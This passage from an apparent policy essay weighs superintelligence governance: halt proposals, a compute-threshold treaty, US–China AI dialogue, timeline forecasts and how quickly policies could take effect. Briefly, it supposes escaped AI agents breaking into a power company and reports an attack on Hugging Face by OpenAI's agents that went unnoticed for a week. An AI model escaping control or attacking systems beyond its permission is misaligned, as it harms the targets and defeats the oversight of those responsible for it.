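Supporters of a halt argue that, under any other policy, a company could publish a good safety plan, pass its audits, report every incident and still build a machine that nobody knows how to control. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). If they are right, regulation can't prevent such a machine unless it includes the power to forbid development.

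The demands have become stronger. The March 2023 letter asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and no leading developer did. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

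The following month, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU AI Act, and require anyone with more than a small cluster of advanced chips to accept monitoring. The researchers set the limit far below what it took to train today's best models, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

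Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each developer, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman promised to match this commitment.

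If competing companies agree to delay better products, they may break competition law, whatever their motives. They would probably need approval from a government, which would have to make sure they weren't also agreeing on prices.

The American government has shown no interest in a slowdown. By 14 September Trump had rejected new guardrails, according to Axios's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026). The White House accord he signed later that month doesn't limit the pace of development. In November he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

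A few members of Congress disagree with him. VOA reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, shared an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, and called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence without waiting for 2027. In the 22 November essay, Wang warned that people would struggle to keep control of machines a thousand times smarter than they are.

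The main argument against a halt is still McGinnis's, that the most ruthless country would ignore it and win. Supporters reply that no country wins by building a machine it can't control, but this would persuade only leaders who think disaster is likely. A president who saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe and a nine-in-ten chance of dominating the world might decide to race. Monitoring data centres could show each side whether the other had stopped, but it couldn't persuade them that stopping was worthwhile.

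### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading, because the Trump administration uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the AI dialogue between the US and China aims to set up a direct channel for the two countries to warn each other about serious AI incidents. He said they also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quoted his remarks in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* adds that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

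None of this would slow development. But if escaped American agents broke into a Chinese power company, for example, the channel could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for a deliberate attack. It would have helped less with the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know for a week that its agents were responsible.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The agreement he described goes further than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But a person who spends only a few seconds on a machine's recommendation could still count as "involved" in a strike. In Geneva that November, the United States opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

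The dialogue modestly supports the idea that these policies lay groundwork for dealing with superintelligence, although it came from a summit, not the weapons talks. Officials who share testing methods might one day use them to check compliance with an agreement. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Working through some together would be a useful and fairly cheap next task for the officials.

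### When might it arrive?

Most published forecasts concern milestones short of superintelligence, and they define those milestones differently:

- Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a chance of about 60% that an AI would build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026).
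- On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecasts in July 2026 were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for a more demanding version.
- The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records. These dates assume that general AI arrives before 2100, and they require it to outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

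The forecasts differ partly because they use different definitions, since AI could design its successor while still doing badly at many other jobs. Incentives may also matter. Clark's company benefits if investors expect rapid progress, though he also sees new models before outsiders do. The Forecasting Research Institute has no such interest, but it has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

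### Two years or twenty-five

The forecasts for superintelligence range from about two years to about 25. Which policies matter most depends on the timeline, because several of them can't take effect within two years.

| Policy | Earliest likely date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| European restriction of a dangerous model | Now | Powers in force since August 2026 |
| Outside audits in Illinois | 2028 | Date in the law |
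| California's registry of AI auditors | 2029 | Date in the law |
| Binding protocol on autonomous weapons | 2031 | Adoption in 2028, then the same delay as the blinding-laser ban |
| Court-ordered break-up of a developer | About 2032 | Almost five years each for the Google and Meta cases |
| Halt agreed by the United States and China | Unknown | No negotiations yet |

The date for the weapons protocol is optimistic because the expert group may not recommend a binding one. The ban on blinding lasers was adopted in October 1995 and took effect in July 1998, after 20 states had accepted it. At that pace, a protocol adopted in November 2028 would take effect in August 2031, and only for the countries that joined.

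If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2028, a weapons treaty would have contributed only diplomatic experience. Illinois might have completed one round of audits. Prosecution would be even slower, as the Volkswagen trials show.

The most useful policies would then be those that governments could adopt within months, such as reports on internal use, protection for whistleblowers, and evaluators inside each developer. Preparing for a halt would be more useful than any of these, even if a halt seemed unlikely, because the others could reveal an uncontrollable system but not stop it. Governments could start by recording where the large clusters of chips are.

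Agreements can come quickly when leaders want them. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union took ten days to settle the final text of a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It took effect that October. But scientists from both sides had been studying since 1958 how to detect tests, and the treaty left out underground tests because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. This is good evidence for doing the technical groundwork before a crisis, though for superintelligence that groundwork would be on monitoring data centres, not drones.

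If superintelligence were 25 years away, limits on autonomous weapons would rank much higher, because they could prevent decades of killing and because there would be time for cheap swarms to cause the kind of catastrophe shown in *Slaughterbots*. Courts could settle when a company is responsible for its agents, and companies would have time to learn from the penalties. An immediate halt would rank lower, since the world could lose many years of medical and economic progress before the danger was close. Legislators would also have to keep updating the rules, such as thresholds based on the number of operations used in training.

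Even a government that expects superintelligence to be 25 years away has reason to start on audits now, because financial auditing still has serious weaknesses more than two decades after Enron collapsed.
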